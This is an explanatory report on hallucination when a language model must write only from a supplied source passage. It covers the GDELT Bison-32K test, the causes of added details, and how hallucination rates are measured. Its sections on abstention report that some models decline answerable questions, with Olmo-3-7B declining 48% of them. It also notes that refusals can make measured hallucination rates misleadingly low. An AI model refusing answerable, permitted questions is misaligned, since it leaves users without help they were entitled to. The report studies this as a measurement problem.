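# Detecting and reducing hallucination when a language model must write only from a given source passage

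## What it means for an answer to stay within its source

Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of text. Given a piece of text, called the prompt, a model writes a continuation, such as an answer, a translation or a summary. The prompt often includes a document. For example, an editor may paste in a wire story and ask for a short version, or a company may connect a chatbot to its product manual. The operator usually tells the model to rely only on that document. Engineers call this practice grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation when a search system picks the document.

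An output stays within its source, the document supplied to the model, if a reader would accept every claim in it as true according to that document alone. Models often fail to meet this standard. They add a date, a place or a quotation that the source lacks, in prose as fluent as the rest. Such additions are usually called hallucinations. *FaithBench* (2024), a test collection of model-written summaries, distinguishes two meanings of the term. Some researchers use it for text that conflicts with knowledge of the world, and others for text that departs from the passage the model received. This report uses the second meaning.

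### Supported and true are different properties

A claim is one checkable statement taken from an output, and a single sentence can hold several. A claim is supported, or faithful, when the source entails it, meaning that if the source is true, the claim must be true as well. Any other content is a hallucination, even if it is correct.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) divides hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts or distorts the source. In the survey's example, the source passage dates the US approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, but the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source doesn't state or imply. In the example of this type, the passage mentions that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started, and the summary adds that China has started them, which the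 passage neither confirms nor rules out.

Whether an answer stays within its source is a separate question from whether it is true. A short news transcript from the GDELT Project's *Hallucinating Detail In Simple Summaries* illustrates the difference. GDELT, which monitors news coverage worldwide, wrote the transcript for a test in 2023. Its two news items report that Donald Trump announced he was running for president again and that Joe Biden is about to travel to China to discuss Ukraine. Trump did announce another run, but Biden never went to China as president. The table sorts four claims about the two items.

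| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the transcript** | Trump announced that he was running again. | Biden will travel to China next week. |
| **Not supported by the transcript** | Trump made the announcement at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida estate. | Biden will meet Xi Jinping in Beijing. |

A system that must stay within its source may write both claims in the top row and neither in the bottom row. A fact-checker who can look beyond the source would instead accept both claims in the left column and neither in the right. The two standards therefore disagree about the top-right and bottom-left claims.

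Not everyone treats the bottom left cell as a fault. Ji and colleagues note that a correct extrinsic addition can supply useful background, and that tolerance is very low in summarization but higher in open conversation, where an engaging reply also counts. The practical reason for strictness is that someone who has only the source and the output cannot tell a correct addition from a wrong one, and wrong ones can be very common. In a keynote lecture, McKeown (2024) summarized a 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues of models that wrote one-sentence news summaries. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and 90% of those were not factual. Those models are old, and the share will differ for newer ones, but readers still cannot tell from the source alone which additions are correct.

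Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide hallucination differently, using a scheme designed for general-purpose assistants. Factuality hallucinations are claims that conflict with real-world facts or that nobody can verify, while faithfulness hallucinations are departures from the user's instruction or the supplied context, as well as internal contradictions. Under this scheme, a model that mentions Mar-a-Lago after being told to use only the transcript has departed from the instruction, which is a faithfulness hallucination even if the detail is true.

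Applying the labels takes judgment. If a transcript gives only Trump's name, calling him a "former president" is strictly a hallucination, since a person can run for president twice without ever having won, but many readers would let it pass. *FaithBench* has two labels for such gray areas, "questionable" and "benign". The same difficulty arises with any detector, a method that labels or scores all or part of an output as supported or unsupported. One common kind is a judge model, a general language model that an operator prompts to do the labeling.

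### How a model writes from a source

A model writes its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it processes the instruction, the source and whatever it has already written, then computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A procedure called decoding turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The model then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

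Each logit depends on the text in the prompt and on the model's parameters, the numbers set in training. The parameters hold parametric knowledge, which the model learned in training and can produce without the source. Huang and colleagues describe how, in the first stage of training, the model practices predicting the next token across an enormous body of text and picks up grammar and facts about the world together. After the words "Trump made the announcement at", the tokens for "Mar-a-Lago" can therefore score highly even if the transcript never mentions the place. An operator cannot simply switch this knowledge off while the model writes a summary, because the model needs the same parameters to process the English of the transcript.

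GDELT Project's *Frontier AI Grand Challenge Problems* argues that most commercial grounding services put newer information into the prompt and leave the rest of the process unchanged. In its example, several leading models received up-to-date reports of South Korea's declaration of martial law in December 2024 and still moved the event to another country, or replaced the head of state with one from an earlier crisis elsewhere. These are intrinsic hallucinations because the reports included the right country. GDELT names no models and gives no counts, so the example shows only that such errors occurred.

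An instruction such as "use only the transcript" reaches the model as tokens in the prompt, just as the transcript does. Huang and colleagues call a model fresh from the first stage of training a completion machine. Developers then train it further on pairs of instructions and good responses, and usually also reward outputs of the kind that people prefer. This later training gives the model a strong tendency to do as the prompt asks, so the instruction can lower the score for "Mar-a-Lago", perhaps by a lot, but the token stays in the vocabulary and can still score highest. The instruction cannot make the addition impossible, as software could by deleting every token absent from the transcript before each choice.

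Decoding also has a setting, temperature, that controls how much chance enters the choice of token. If token *i* has logit *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with logits of 5, 4 and 2. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. At 0.2 the first token takes 99.3% and the second most of the remainder. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software just takes the token with the highest logit every time.

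A low temperature keeps the model from sampling improbable tokens by chance, and some practitioners recommend it as a cure for hallucination. But the temperature formula doesn't account for whether the source supports a token, so if the highest-scoring token is unsupported, lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to choose it. GDELT Project's *No Vector Databases & Embeddings Don't Mitigate LLM Hallucination* similarly argues that a low temperature can reduce hallucination significantly but produces stilted text that copies the source, and that some hallucination remains even at zero.

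### The GDELT test

The GDELT Project tested Bison-32K, a Google model from the PaLM family, on the two-item transcript. GDELT prompted the model to divide the transcript into stories and write a title, description and summary for each. It set the temperature to 0.2 and left the other settings at their defaults.

The model identified the two stories correctly but added much that was not in them. It dated Trump's run to 2024, placed the announcement at Mar-a-Lago, and quoted him as running to "save America" and to "make America great again." It also wrote that Biden was meeting Xi Jinping to look for ways to end the war in Ukraine, and that trade and climate change were on the agenda too.

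GDELT then added a sentence to the prompt: "Do not use any information beyond what is in the transcript below." It describes the result as identical, and every addition did come back, but inside one quotation "save America" had become "save our country." That change is easier to explain if the model was composing the quotation than if it was recalling one.

At a temperature of 0, the first slogan disappeared but everything else stayed, including the year, the estate and the meeting with Xi. GDELT does not specify whether this run or the next used the prompt with the added restriction.

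GDELT set the temperature to 0.99 to maximize randomness. A temperature so close to 1 leaves the model's own probabilities almost unchanged, and that was enough for the output to depart considerably from the transcript. The output now described Trump as surrounded by family and supporters and criticizing the Biden administration. It moved the meeting with Xi to Beijing, added Taiwan and regional security to the topics, and included a quotation about it attributed to the White House. It also listed three top stories where the transcript had two. The third was a winter storm on the East Coast, with blizzard warnings and millions of people in its path from Virginia to Maine.

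In the last run, at a temperature of 0.2, GDELT sent the model a request containing no story, and the model wrote four. A Florida man stole 100 golf balls from a driving range, a woman in Texas gave birth to sextuplets, a study in a named medical journal linked cell phones to cancer, and President Obama, who had left office in January 2017, signed an executive order on climate change. When the source is empty, the model should abstain, which means declining to answer or replying that the source does not contain the answer. A source has sufficient context when it holds enough information for a plausible answer to the question asked, and an empty source is the extreme case of one that does not. The two-item transcript was a milder case. One sentence has enough material for a title, but not for a title, a description and a summary, and that shortage is one likely cause of the additions.

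The next table labels what the model added to the Trump item across the four runs that had a transcript.

| Addition | Runs | Type | Compared with the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump is a former president | All four | Extrinsic | True |
| The run is for 2024 | All four | Extrinsic | True |
| The announcement took place at Mar-a-Lago in Florida | All four | Extrinsic | True |
| "Make America great again" as a reason or promise | All four | Extrinsic | A real Trump slogan; its use here needs checking against the speech |
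| "Save America" | First run, at 0.2 | Extrinsic | Exact words need checking against the speech |
| "Save our country" | Run with the restriction, at 0.2 | Extrinsic | Exact words need checking against the speech |
| Family and supporters surrounded Trump | 0.99 | Extrinsic | Needs checking against coverage of the event |
| Trump criticized the Biden administration | 0.99 | Extrinsic | True |

Every addition is extrinsic, and none contradicts the transcript. Much of the added material is also correct, which is unsurprising for an event that newspapers covered so heavily. But in the Biden item, the model added the same kind of details, in the same confident tone, to a trip that never happened.

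GDELT published the test in the last days of September 2023. The GDELT Project's blog archive lists it directly after *Deep Linking Democracy*, a data release that runs to midday on September 27. The next entry, a *Large-Token LLMs* post on two C-SPAN broadcasts, still says the group first tried the 32K model "earlier this month." Google Cloud's *Release notes archive* lists updated Bison text models on December 6. The test is therefore an example from an early model and doesn't indicate how often a current one would do the same.

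It also gives little indication of how often Bison-32K did so. GDELT published one output per setting, and a second run may differ at any temperature above zero. In an earlier *Large-Token LLMs* post, GDELT twice gave the same model the same request to summarize an ABC news broadcast. One summary put an insurance payout in a murder case at $4 million and the other at $5 million. A single pair of outputs therefore cannot measure the effect of the added restriction. If the restriction had cut the share of runs with invented details from 100% to 50%, one trial would still have missed the improvement half the time.

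The result also does not carry over to longer sources. In *Experiments In Meme Tracking*, GDELT gave Bison a full news article, and repeated runs at temperatures from 0 to 0.4 matched one another and largely copied the article. But a longer source does not guarantee a faithful summary. GDELT Project's *Hallucination In Summarization* describes ChatGPT, a different model, inserting a story that had never aired into its summary of a whole evening broadcast. ChatGPT built the story from a real report on a Chinese spy balloon, reversing the key details.

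Five outputs are too few to support the claim in the subtitle of GDELT's post that grounding "doesn't work" against hallucination. They do show that neither a restriction in the prompt nor a temperature of zero guarantees an answer without additions, since one failure is enough to disprove a guarantee. Comparing remedies requires a hallucination rate, which is the share of outputs, sentences or claims that a checker finds unsupported, measured over many sources and repeated runs. The rate must be reported with its unit because the choice of unit can change the result. The first GDELT run has a rate of 100% when counted by output but a lower rate when counted by claim, because the model also repeated information that was in the transcript.

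## Why models add to a source they were told to stay within

Bison-32K probably added to GDELT's one-sentence stories partly because they held too little for the output GDELT requested. Researchers have found evidence for three other causes: training examples that themselves contain additions, knowledge the model retains from training, and long reasoning before the answer. Several causes can contribute to one output, but they need different remedies, so it helps an operator to know which ones apply.

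### A request too large for its source

If an operator asks for 100 words about a 15-word sentence, the model has about 85 words left after restating it and no more supported facts to use. It can repeat itself, stop early or add something. News summaries in its training data seldom repeat themselves, so tokens that begin a new detail probably score higher than tokens that begin a repetition.

*FaithBench* reports in an appendix that some models, but not all, hallucinated more on shorter passages, and did so by adding information, which fits this account. However, *FaithBench* deliberately uses summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, so they are not a representative sample of ordinary output.

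Vectara, a company several of whose staff worked on *FaithBench*, found the reverse on its public leaderboard, where hallucination rates generally rose with article length. The leaderboard ranks models by how often they hallucinate when summarizing more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. A detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. To see the effect of length, Vectara sorted the articles into ten groups from shortest to longest and compared the rates.

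Both results could be right if short and long sources lead to different errors. A model can run out of facts in a short source, which makes it more likely to add material of its own. With a long source, it must find the relevant facts and combine them correctly, and it may attach a figure to the wrong company or drop a condition. If this explanation is right, additions should be the main error on short sources, and misreadings should become more common as sources get longer.

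Evidence from short sources fits the first half of that prediction. In *DELUCIONQA*, Sadat, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer questions about a Jeep from passages of its manual. The passages averaged between 160 and 420 tokens, depending on the search method. Crowd workers marked each sentence of the answer as supported by the passage, in conflict with it, or neither. Of 2,038 answers, 738 (36%) contained a hallucination. Conflicts were very rare, so nearly all the hallucinations were additions.

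The same data allow a weak test of whether source length matters. Two of the search methods used the same style of prompt, but one supplied the single best passage and the other the best three. Hallucinations appeared in 28.9% of answers written from one passage (162 tokens on average) and 23.2% of answers written from three (421 tokens on average). We would expect this difference if models hallucinate because the source has too little material. However, the three-passage group had only 258 answers, and a gap of under six points could be chance.

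The second half of the prediction is harder to check, because Vectara's detector gives each summary a single score that doesn't separate additions from misreadings. In Vectara's results, models hallucinated more on complex articles, such as a technical manual for a processor, than on simple ones, which points to misreading. But two features of the leaderboard could produce the trend with article length even if models misread long articles no more often than short ones.

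Vectara's prompt caps each summary at 20% of the source's length, so a 50-word passage permits a summary of at most 10 words, which leaves almost no room for padding. The prompt also lets the model reply that it can't summarize a text with insufficient content, and Vectara leaves those refusals out of the hallucination rate. These rules suppress the error that *FaithBench* found on short passages.

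The unit of counting also matters, because the share of summaries with an unsupported claim can rise with article length even if the rate per claim stays the same. A longer article permits a longer summary, which usually makes more claims. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with 5 claims has about a 5% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and one with 50 claims has about a 39% chance.

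The two-error explanation is therefore plausible, and well supported for short sources, but Vectara's trend does not confirm it. A better test would hold summary length constant, vary source length, and count additions and misreadings separately for each claim.

An operator can recognize a request that is too large for its source by checking whether the longer outputs contain more additions. In the first run of the GDELT Project test, both titles stayed within the transcript, the descriptions added a little, and the summaries added the most. A more direct check is to have the same model write only a title from the same source. If the additions disappear, the original request was too large.

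### Training examples that contain additions

A summarization model is trained on many pairs of a document and a reference summary, usually written by a person. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of each word in the reference, given the document and the preceding words. It does not check whether the document supports the word. If the reference includes "2016" and the document contains no year, training still makes "2016" more likely, and over many such pairs the model learns to add details that are not in the document.

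*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem in a collection of 226,711 BBC articles. Each article's opening sentence is used as the reference summary, and the rest of the article is the source. BBC journalists wrote those sentences as introductions, not as summaries, so they often contain facts that appear nowhere else in the article.

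The researchers sampled 500 articles that the models had not seen in training. For each article, three trained annotators read the journalist's sentence and sentences from four summarization models, marked every unsupported stretch of text, and labeled it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one of the same words. The table gives the share of one-sentence summaries with each kind of error.

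| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen, which can copy words from the article | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S, which also uses the article's topics | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S, trained only on the BBC pairs | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S, trained first on general text | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

All four models hallucinated in more than 70% of their summaries, and by the same standard so did the journalists whose summaries they were trained on. The models added information somewhat less often than the journalists, so the training data could account for all of their additions. But it can't explain why the models misread the article more than twice as often. Maynez and colleagues attribute the misreadings to the models' weak grasp of the document as a whole.

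PtGen, the copying model, made the fewest extrinsic errors (additions to the source) of any model but the most intrinsic errors (misreadings of it), so the two can vary separately. Copying keeps a model's vocabulary close to the article, but the model can still combine copied words into a false statement. For example, PtGen called Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative candidate for mayor of London, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The article mentions UKIP only as a party whose supporters Goldsmith hoped to attract.

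The journalists' additions were presumably true, since they knew the story, but most of the models' additions were not. The 90% error rate that McKeown cited comes from a second round of this study, in which annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check 1,869 hallucinated summaries. The models had learned to add a year or a first name but could not reliably supply the right one. The test was strict, however, because a sentence counted as factual only if all three annotators agreed that the whole sentence was. A correct year next to an invented name therefore counted as an error.

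BertS2S, which was trained on a large body of general text before the BBC pairs, produced the most faithful summaries and the largest share of true additions. More background knowledge made its additions more accurate, but about 64% of its summaries still contained an addition.

Conversation data have a similar flaw. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) audited three collections of human dialogues in which one speaker received a short text about the topic and was supposed to draw on it. Two linguists compared 200 replies from each collection with the text the speaker had been given. They then did the same for replies from three models trained on each collection. The table shows the share of replies that were wholly or partly unsupported.

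| Writer | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speakers | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-2 and DoHA hallucinated more often than people did on all three collections, so they amplified the fault in their training data. CTRL, which was built to favor supported content, did much better on Wizard of Wikipedia and about as well as people on the other two. However, 42% of its Wizard of Wikipedia replies stayed within the text but failed to respond sensibly to the other speaker, mostly because CTRL copied large chunks of the text.

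These rates look worse than they are, because Dziri and colleagues count any opinion or personal experience that isn't in the text as a hallucination. Such remarks made up between 51% and 62% of the hallucinations in the human-written responses. Saying "I loved it" in a chat about a film is harmless, but a model can't learn from these examples that it may add an opinion but not a date, because training penalizes neither.

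People went beyond the supplied texts at nearly the same rate in all three datasets, although the texts averaged 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 300 in TopicalChat. These were lively conversations in which people had few incentives to stay close to the text.

It is less clear why the models amplified the problem. Dziri and colleagues suggest several mechanisms but don't test them. During training, for example, a model always continues from a human's words, but in use it continues from its own, so an early mistake can lead to more. Random sampling at decoding may also pick an unsupported word when a supported one was the most probable.

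The mix of training examples still has a measurable effect on current general-purpose models, which learn from far broader data than these older models did. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models on different proportions of examples that called for an answer and examples that called for abstention. A larger share of answering examples improved the answers but also led to more that the source didn't support, while a larger share of abstention examples reduced hallucination but made the models decline questions they could have answered. Because the researchers changed the training data directly, this is stronger evidence of cause than a similarity between models and their references.

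Additions learned from training data tend to recur in the same form. If a model adds a year to every summary or an opinion to every reply, whatever the subject, it probably learned to do so in training. An operator who trained a model on in-house examples can check a sample of them for additions by comparing each reference output with its source. Someone using a commercial model usually can't see the training data and has to infer the pattern from many outputs.

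### Knowledge retained from training

A model's parametric knowledge can override a source that contradicts it or fill a gap where the source has no answer. Researchers test for the first by giving the model passages that contradict common knowledge, and for the second by removing the answer from the passage.

Experiments have given sharply different results for how often models follow a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of these experiments. In a 2021 study, Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with a different name, and models still gave the remembered answer 47% of the time. In a 2024 study, Xie and colleagues had a language model write fluent passages that contradicted the remembered answer, and the models they tested followed those passages 96% of the time.

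The comparison attributes the gap to the quality of the contrary evidence. Swapping a name in a passage can leave other details that support the old answer. If an article is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still mentions the Seine, most of its words still fit Paris. A passage written from the start around the new answer has no such leftover details. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) likewise reports that coherent evidence in the prompt strongly affects which answer a model gives. The number of passages also matters. In a 2022 experiment by Chen and colleagues, models that received 50 to 100 passages instead of one gave memorized answers less than 3.6% of the time.

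A model can follow a plausible source even when it should rely on its own knowledge. In a 2025 study that *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* also cites, GPT-5.2 got 89.2% of questions right on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the prompt contained highly plausible text that contradicted that knowledge. So parametric knowledge doesn't always override the source. This susceptibility would harm a general assistant, but it helps a system that must stay within its source.

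Models have more trouble staying within a source when it is implausible. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) paired about 1,000 grade-school science questions with passages written to support a wrong answer, for example that wood is magnetic. The prompt told the model to use only the passage. According to the summary in *HalluLens* (2025), a later set of hallucination tests, models often reverted to common knowledge.

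Newer models still have the problem. Zhang and colleagues built a test in which each question appears twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a slightly altered passage that doesn't. A model makes the right decision on a pair if it answers with the first passage and abstains with the second. A stricter score also requires the answer to be correct. One part of the test uses ordinary passages, and another uses passages that contradict common knowledge. The table shows the share of pairs on which three of the models succeeded, with extended reasoning switched off for Qwen.

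| Model | Ordinary: right decision | Ordinary: right answer too | Contrary: right decision | Contrary: right answer too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 75.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 71.4% | 67.4% | 67.3% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.2% | 57.8% | 55.3% | 26.3% |

When given contrary passages, the models chose whether to answer or abstain nearly as accurately as before, but they gave the answer in the passage far less often. They most likely detected that the passage dealt with the question and then answered from memory. An evaluation that only checked whether a model answered or abstained would miss most of these errors.

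When a passage doesn't contain the answer, nothing in it contradicts the answer a model remembers, so only the instruction to abstain discourages the model from giving it. Ming and colleagues tested this on about 2,400 questions by rewriting each passage so that it stayed on topic but no longer held the answer. They told the models to reply "unknown" in such cases and set the temperature to 0. All 18 models scored lower than on the original passages, by 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, had the largest drop, from 75.8% to 7.4%, meaning that it almost never replied "unknown" when the answer was missing.

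Zhang and colleagues found the same imbalance in most of the 39 models they tested. On average across the parts of the test, Gemma-4-31B answered 23% of the questions whose passages lacked the answer, and Llama-3.3-70B answered 33%. Both declined fewer than 8% of the questions they could have answered. A few models leaned the other way, including Olmo-3-7B, which answered only 12% of the unanswerable questions but declined 48% of the answerable ones.

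When a model gives an answer the passage doesn't support, it may be remembering something or guessing from what was left of the passage. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed the evidence and counted how often the model still gave the correct answer. They call this internal knowledge leakage, and it accounts for part of the over-answering. The measure wrongly counts lucky guesses as memory and misses memories that are false or outdated.

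In the Jeep study, Sadat and colleagues examined 240 cases in which ChatGPT had said it couldn't answer, and only 20 of the passages contained the answer. The model's refusals were mostly sound, but it didn't refuse often enough. The researchers name over-reliance on knowledge from training and poor search results as common sources of hallucination, but their labels don't show how many errors each caused.

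Operators can check whether a model is drawing on knowledge from its training by changing the names in the source. GDELT Project's *When Ukraine Praised Russia For "Delivering" Weapons* reports that models seemed to interpret ambiguous passages remarkably well, but lost most of that ability when the names were changed. The same check can help explain why a model added a detail. If an invented politician replaces Trump in the transcript and Mar-a-Lago drops out of the summary, the detail came from what the model knew about Trump. If the model now names some other venue, it is adding a location because the requested format calls for one, and asking for less is the better fix.

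### Longer reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, sometimes at great length, and operators can often set how much of this text a model produces. The steps help with mathematics and programming, but the evidence that they make summaries more faithful is poor, even though they give the model room to compare a draft with the source.

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, had GPT-5 summarize how-to articles, scientific papers and tables at reasoning settings from minimal to high. They scored the summaries with two automatic measures of faithfulness, SummaC and AlignScore. Both scores fell as the model reasoned more, AlignScore more steeply. Similarity to human-written summaries barely changed, so the drop in faithfulness didn't come with better summaries.

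A reasoning model can be more faithful than other models even if it becomes less faithful as its reasoning gets longer. At a medium reasoning setting, GPT-5 had the best average faithfulness scores in the main comparison, which included two older reasoning models and GPT-4.1 with nine prompting methods. Human raters also judged it the most faithful of the five systems they compared.

Yuan and Zhang kept the prompt fixed and allowed Gemini 2.5 Flash 0, 256 or 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Its scores showed no clear trend. Higher scores are better on both measures.

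| Source | Measure | 0 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | SummaC | 0.322 | 0.328 | 0.318 |
| News articles | AlignScore | 0.492 | 0.616 | 0.528 |
| Scientific papers | SummaC | 0.483 | 0.476 | 0.532 |
| Scientific papers | AlignScore | 0.878 | 0.976 | 0.747 |
| Tables | SummaC | 0.307 | 0.294 | 0.296 |
| Tables | AlignScore | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.987 |

AlignScore was highest at the middle reasoning budget for all three kinds of source, but on scientific papers the largest budget gave the best SummaC score and the worst AlignScore. The study used 100 documents per dataset and one run per document, so these figures can't establish an ideal amount of reasoning, but they do show that the decline in GPT-5 isn't universal.

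*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) also found that reasoning made summaries more complete and more concise but no more faithful. The faithfulness of Qwen3-235B fell slightly, from 95.3% in its standard version to 93.9% in its thinking version, while GLM-4.6 scored 95.5% with and without reasoning. On Vectara's leaderboard, several prominent reasoning models had hallucination rates above 10%, but the leaderboard compares different models, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

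Longer replies may explain part of the harm. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of multi-turn conversations, found that reasoning models hallucinated less than others, but raising their reasoning effort didn't consistently help. Models with stronger reasoning wrote longer, more detailed replies, with more claims that could be wrong. The test lets models search the web instead of confining them to one passage, so it is better evidence that longer replies leave more room for error than of any particular hallucination rate.

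A model's reasoning steps can also introduce unsupported material. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) studied small reasoning models that answered questions from a supplied passage. Hallucinations were more pronounced in the steps than in the final answers, and some correct answers followed from steps that the passage didn't support. A model reads its own steps along with the source before it writes its answer, so it can repeat a detail invented in a step as if it came from the passage.

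Reasoning can also make a model less likely to abstain. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve Qwen models with thinking switched on and off. With thinking on, ten of them answered more of the unanswerable questions and declined fewer of the answerable ones. Qwen3.6-27B answered 56.6% of the unanswerable questions, up from 27.9%, and declined 2.1% of the answerable ones, down from 6.4%. The reasoning steps apparently helped it arrive at an answer whether or not the passage contained one.

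The other two models were exceptions. Thinking made almost no difference to Qwen3.5-2B, and it cut unsupported answering by Qwen3.5-9B from 32.1% to 17.3%. With thinking on, the 9B model made the right decision on 74.7% of question pairs, the best result of any model tested. But thinking raised the rate of unsupported answering by the larger Qwen3.5-27B from 30.4% to 53.5%. Neither a model's size nor its family therefore predicts the effect of thinking, so an operator has to measure it.

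*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without extended reasoning in settings where software could determine every correct answer: a simple grid-based game, chess positions, and records of command-line work. Each setting gives the model information and tests whether its claims agree with that information, though none involves summarizing a document.

In the grid game, reasoning lowered error rates on questions about what the models were shown, from 2.8% to 1.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. But it raised error rates on questions about the consequences of an action, from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. Liu and colleagues suggest that simulating future events gives a model more opportunities to invent plausible intermediate states.

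In chess, reasoning cut GPT-5.5's overall error rate from 48.3% to 0.3%, Sonnet's from 39.7% to 19.8%, and Opus's from 33.3% to 24.7%. The board and the rules completely determine the answer, so the model only has to work it out and has no missing information to fill in.

On the command-line records, reasoning had a mixed effect on abstention. Sonnet improved steadily with more reasoning, from 79.2% to 86.2% of questions right, with gains on every type of question. GPT-5.5 rose from 86.4% to 94.9% overall once it had any reasoning. But on questions where it should have replied that the answer couldn't be determined, three of its four reasoning settings did worse than no reasoning, and only the second-highest did better.

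The results in *HalluWorld* may overstate the benefits of reasoning. Standard models were limited to 256 tokens for their answers, while reasoning models had about 16,000 tokens for thinking, so standard models had little room to work through a problem even in their visible answers. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the gap between the two groups on the command-line tasks as an upper bound on the real difference in ability.

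Together, the experiments suggest that reasoning helps most when the source contains everything needed for an answer that takes several steps to derive. It is riskier when the source lacks the answer or the task is only to shorten a text. To check whether reasoning is adding material, an operator can run the same sources several times each at the lowest and highest reasoning settings, then compare the number of unsupported claims per output and the share of all claims that are unsupported. If only the number rises, the model is making more claims at the same error rate, and a length limit may be enough. If the share rises too, the reasoning itself is probably making the model less faithful to the source. Where the provider shows the reasoning text, the operator can search it to see whether an unsupported detail first appeared there.

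## Measuring how often outputs go beyond the source

A hallucination rate is easy to calculate once the outputs are labeled. Before that, researchers must choose the sources, the instruction, the unit to label, what the labels mean and how to treat refusals. Published rates for the same model differ several-fold, largely because these choices differ.

### The choices behind a rate

A hallucination rate applies to the kind of source it was measured on. Vectara's leaderboard originally used 1,000 articles. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes them as mostly short, with half between 42 and 424 words. On April 29, 2025, Vectara listed Gemini-2.0-Flash at 0.7% and o3-mini-high at 0.8%. In November 2025 Vectara switched to about 7,700 longer and more varied articles, and the lowest rate on the new list was 3.3%. It also changed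 the prompt then, so the articles may not account for the whole increase.

The fewer sources a test uses, the larger the difference in rates that could be due to chance. If a share *p* of *n* outputs contains a hallucination, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a rate of 10%, the margin is about 6 percentage points with 100 outputs and 0.7 with 7,700. Running a few sources many times doesn't narrow the margin as much, because the runs share whatever makes those sources easy or hard.

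Everything compared has to use the same instruction, which should match the one in actual use. Vectara's November 2025 prompt caps the length and requires the model to use only the passage, draw no inferences, omit any preamble and keep the passage's tone. A company whose chatbot writes full paragraphs to customers would probably get a different hallucination rate from the same model, because it needs the model to write more from each source.

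The rate can be the share of outputs, sentences or claims that go beyond the source. For example, a model might write "Trump, a former president, announced at Mar-a-Lago that he would run in 2024" from a transcript that mentions only the announcement. The sentence makes four claims, three of them unsupported, so the rate is 75% by claim and 100% by sentence.

The gap between the share of claims that are unsupported and the share of answers containing one grows quickly as outputs get longer. If a share *p* of claims is unsupported and errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims has a 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. With 2% of claims unsupported, that chance is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 33% for a 20-claim answer. A vendor could therefore report a 2% error rate while a customer finds errors in about a third of the same answers. To keep 95%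 of such answers free of unsupported claims, the share of unsupported claims would have to fall to about 0.26%, or one in 390.

When several annotators label the same output, a study needs a rule for combining their labels. Maynez and colleagues required all three annotators to agree before a BBC summary counted as hallucinated. The original evaluation of *FaithBench* used the most severe label that any annotator gave. When annotators disagree, requiring unanimity gives a lower hallucination rate than using the most severe label, even though the annotations are the same.

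Refusals can make a model's hallucination rate misleadingly low. Suppose a model hallucinates in 2% of its summaries of 900 easy articles and in 50% of its summaries of 100 hard ones, for an overall rate of 6.8%. If it refuses all the hard articles and the refusals aren't counted, its rate falls to 2%, although its summaries are no better. Vectara therefore publishes an answer rate beside the hallucination rate, and its chart of the 25 best models at launch included only models that answered at least 95% of the time. Another solution is to count an unhelpful reply as a failure, which works when the source contains the answer. When it doesn't, a refusal is correct, so an operator should score those sources separately.

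### How people label outputs and why they disagree

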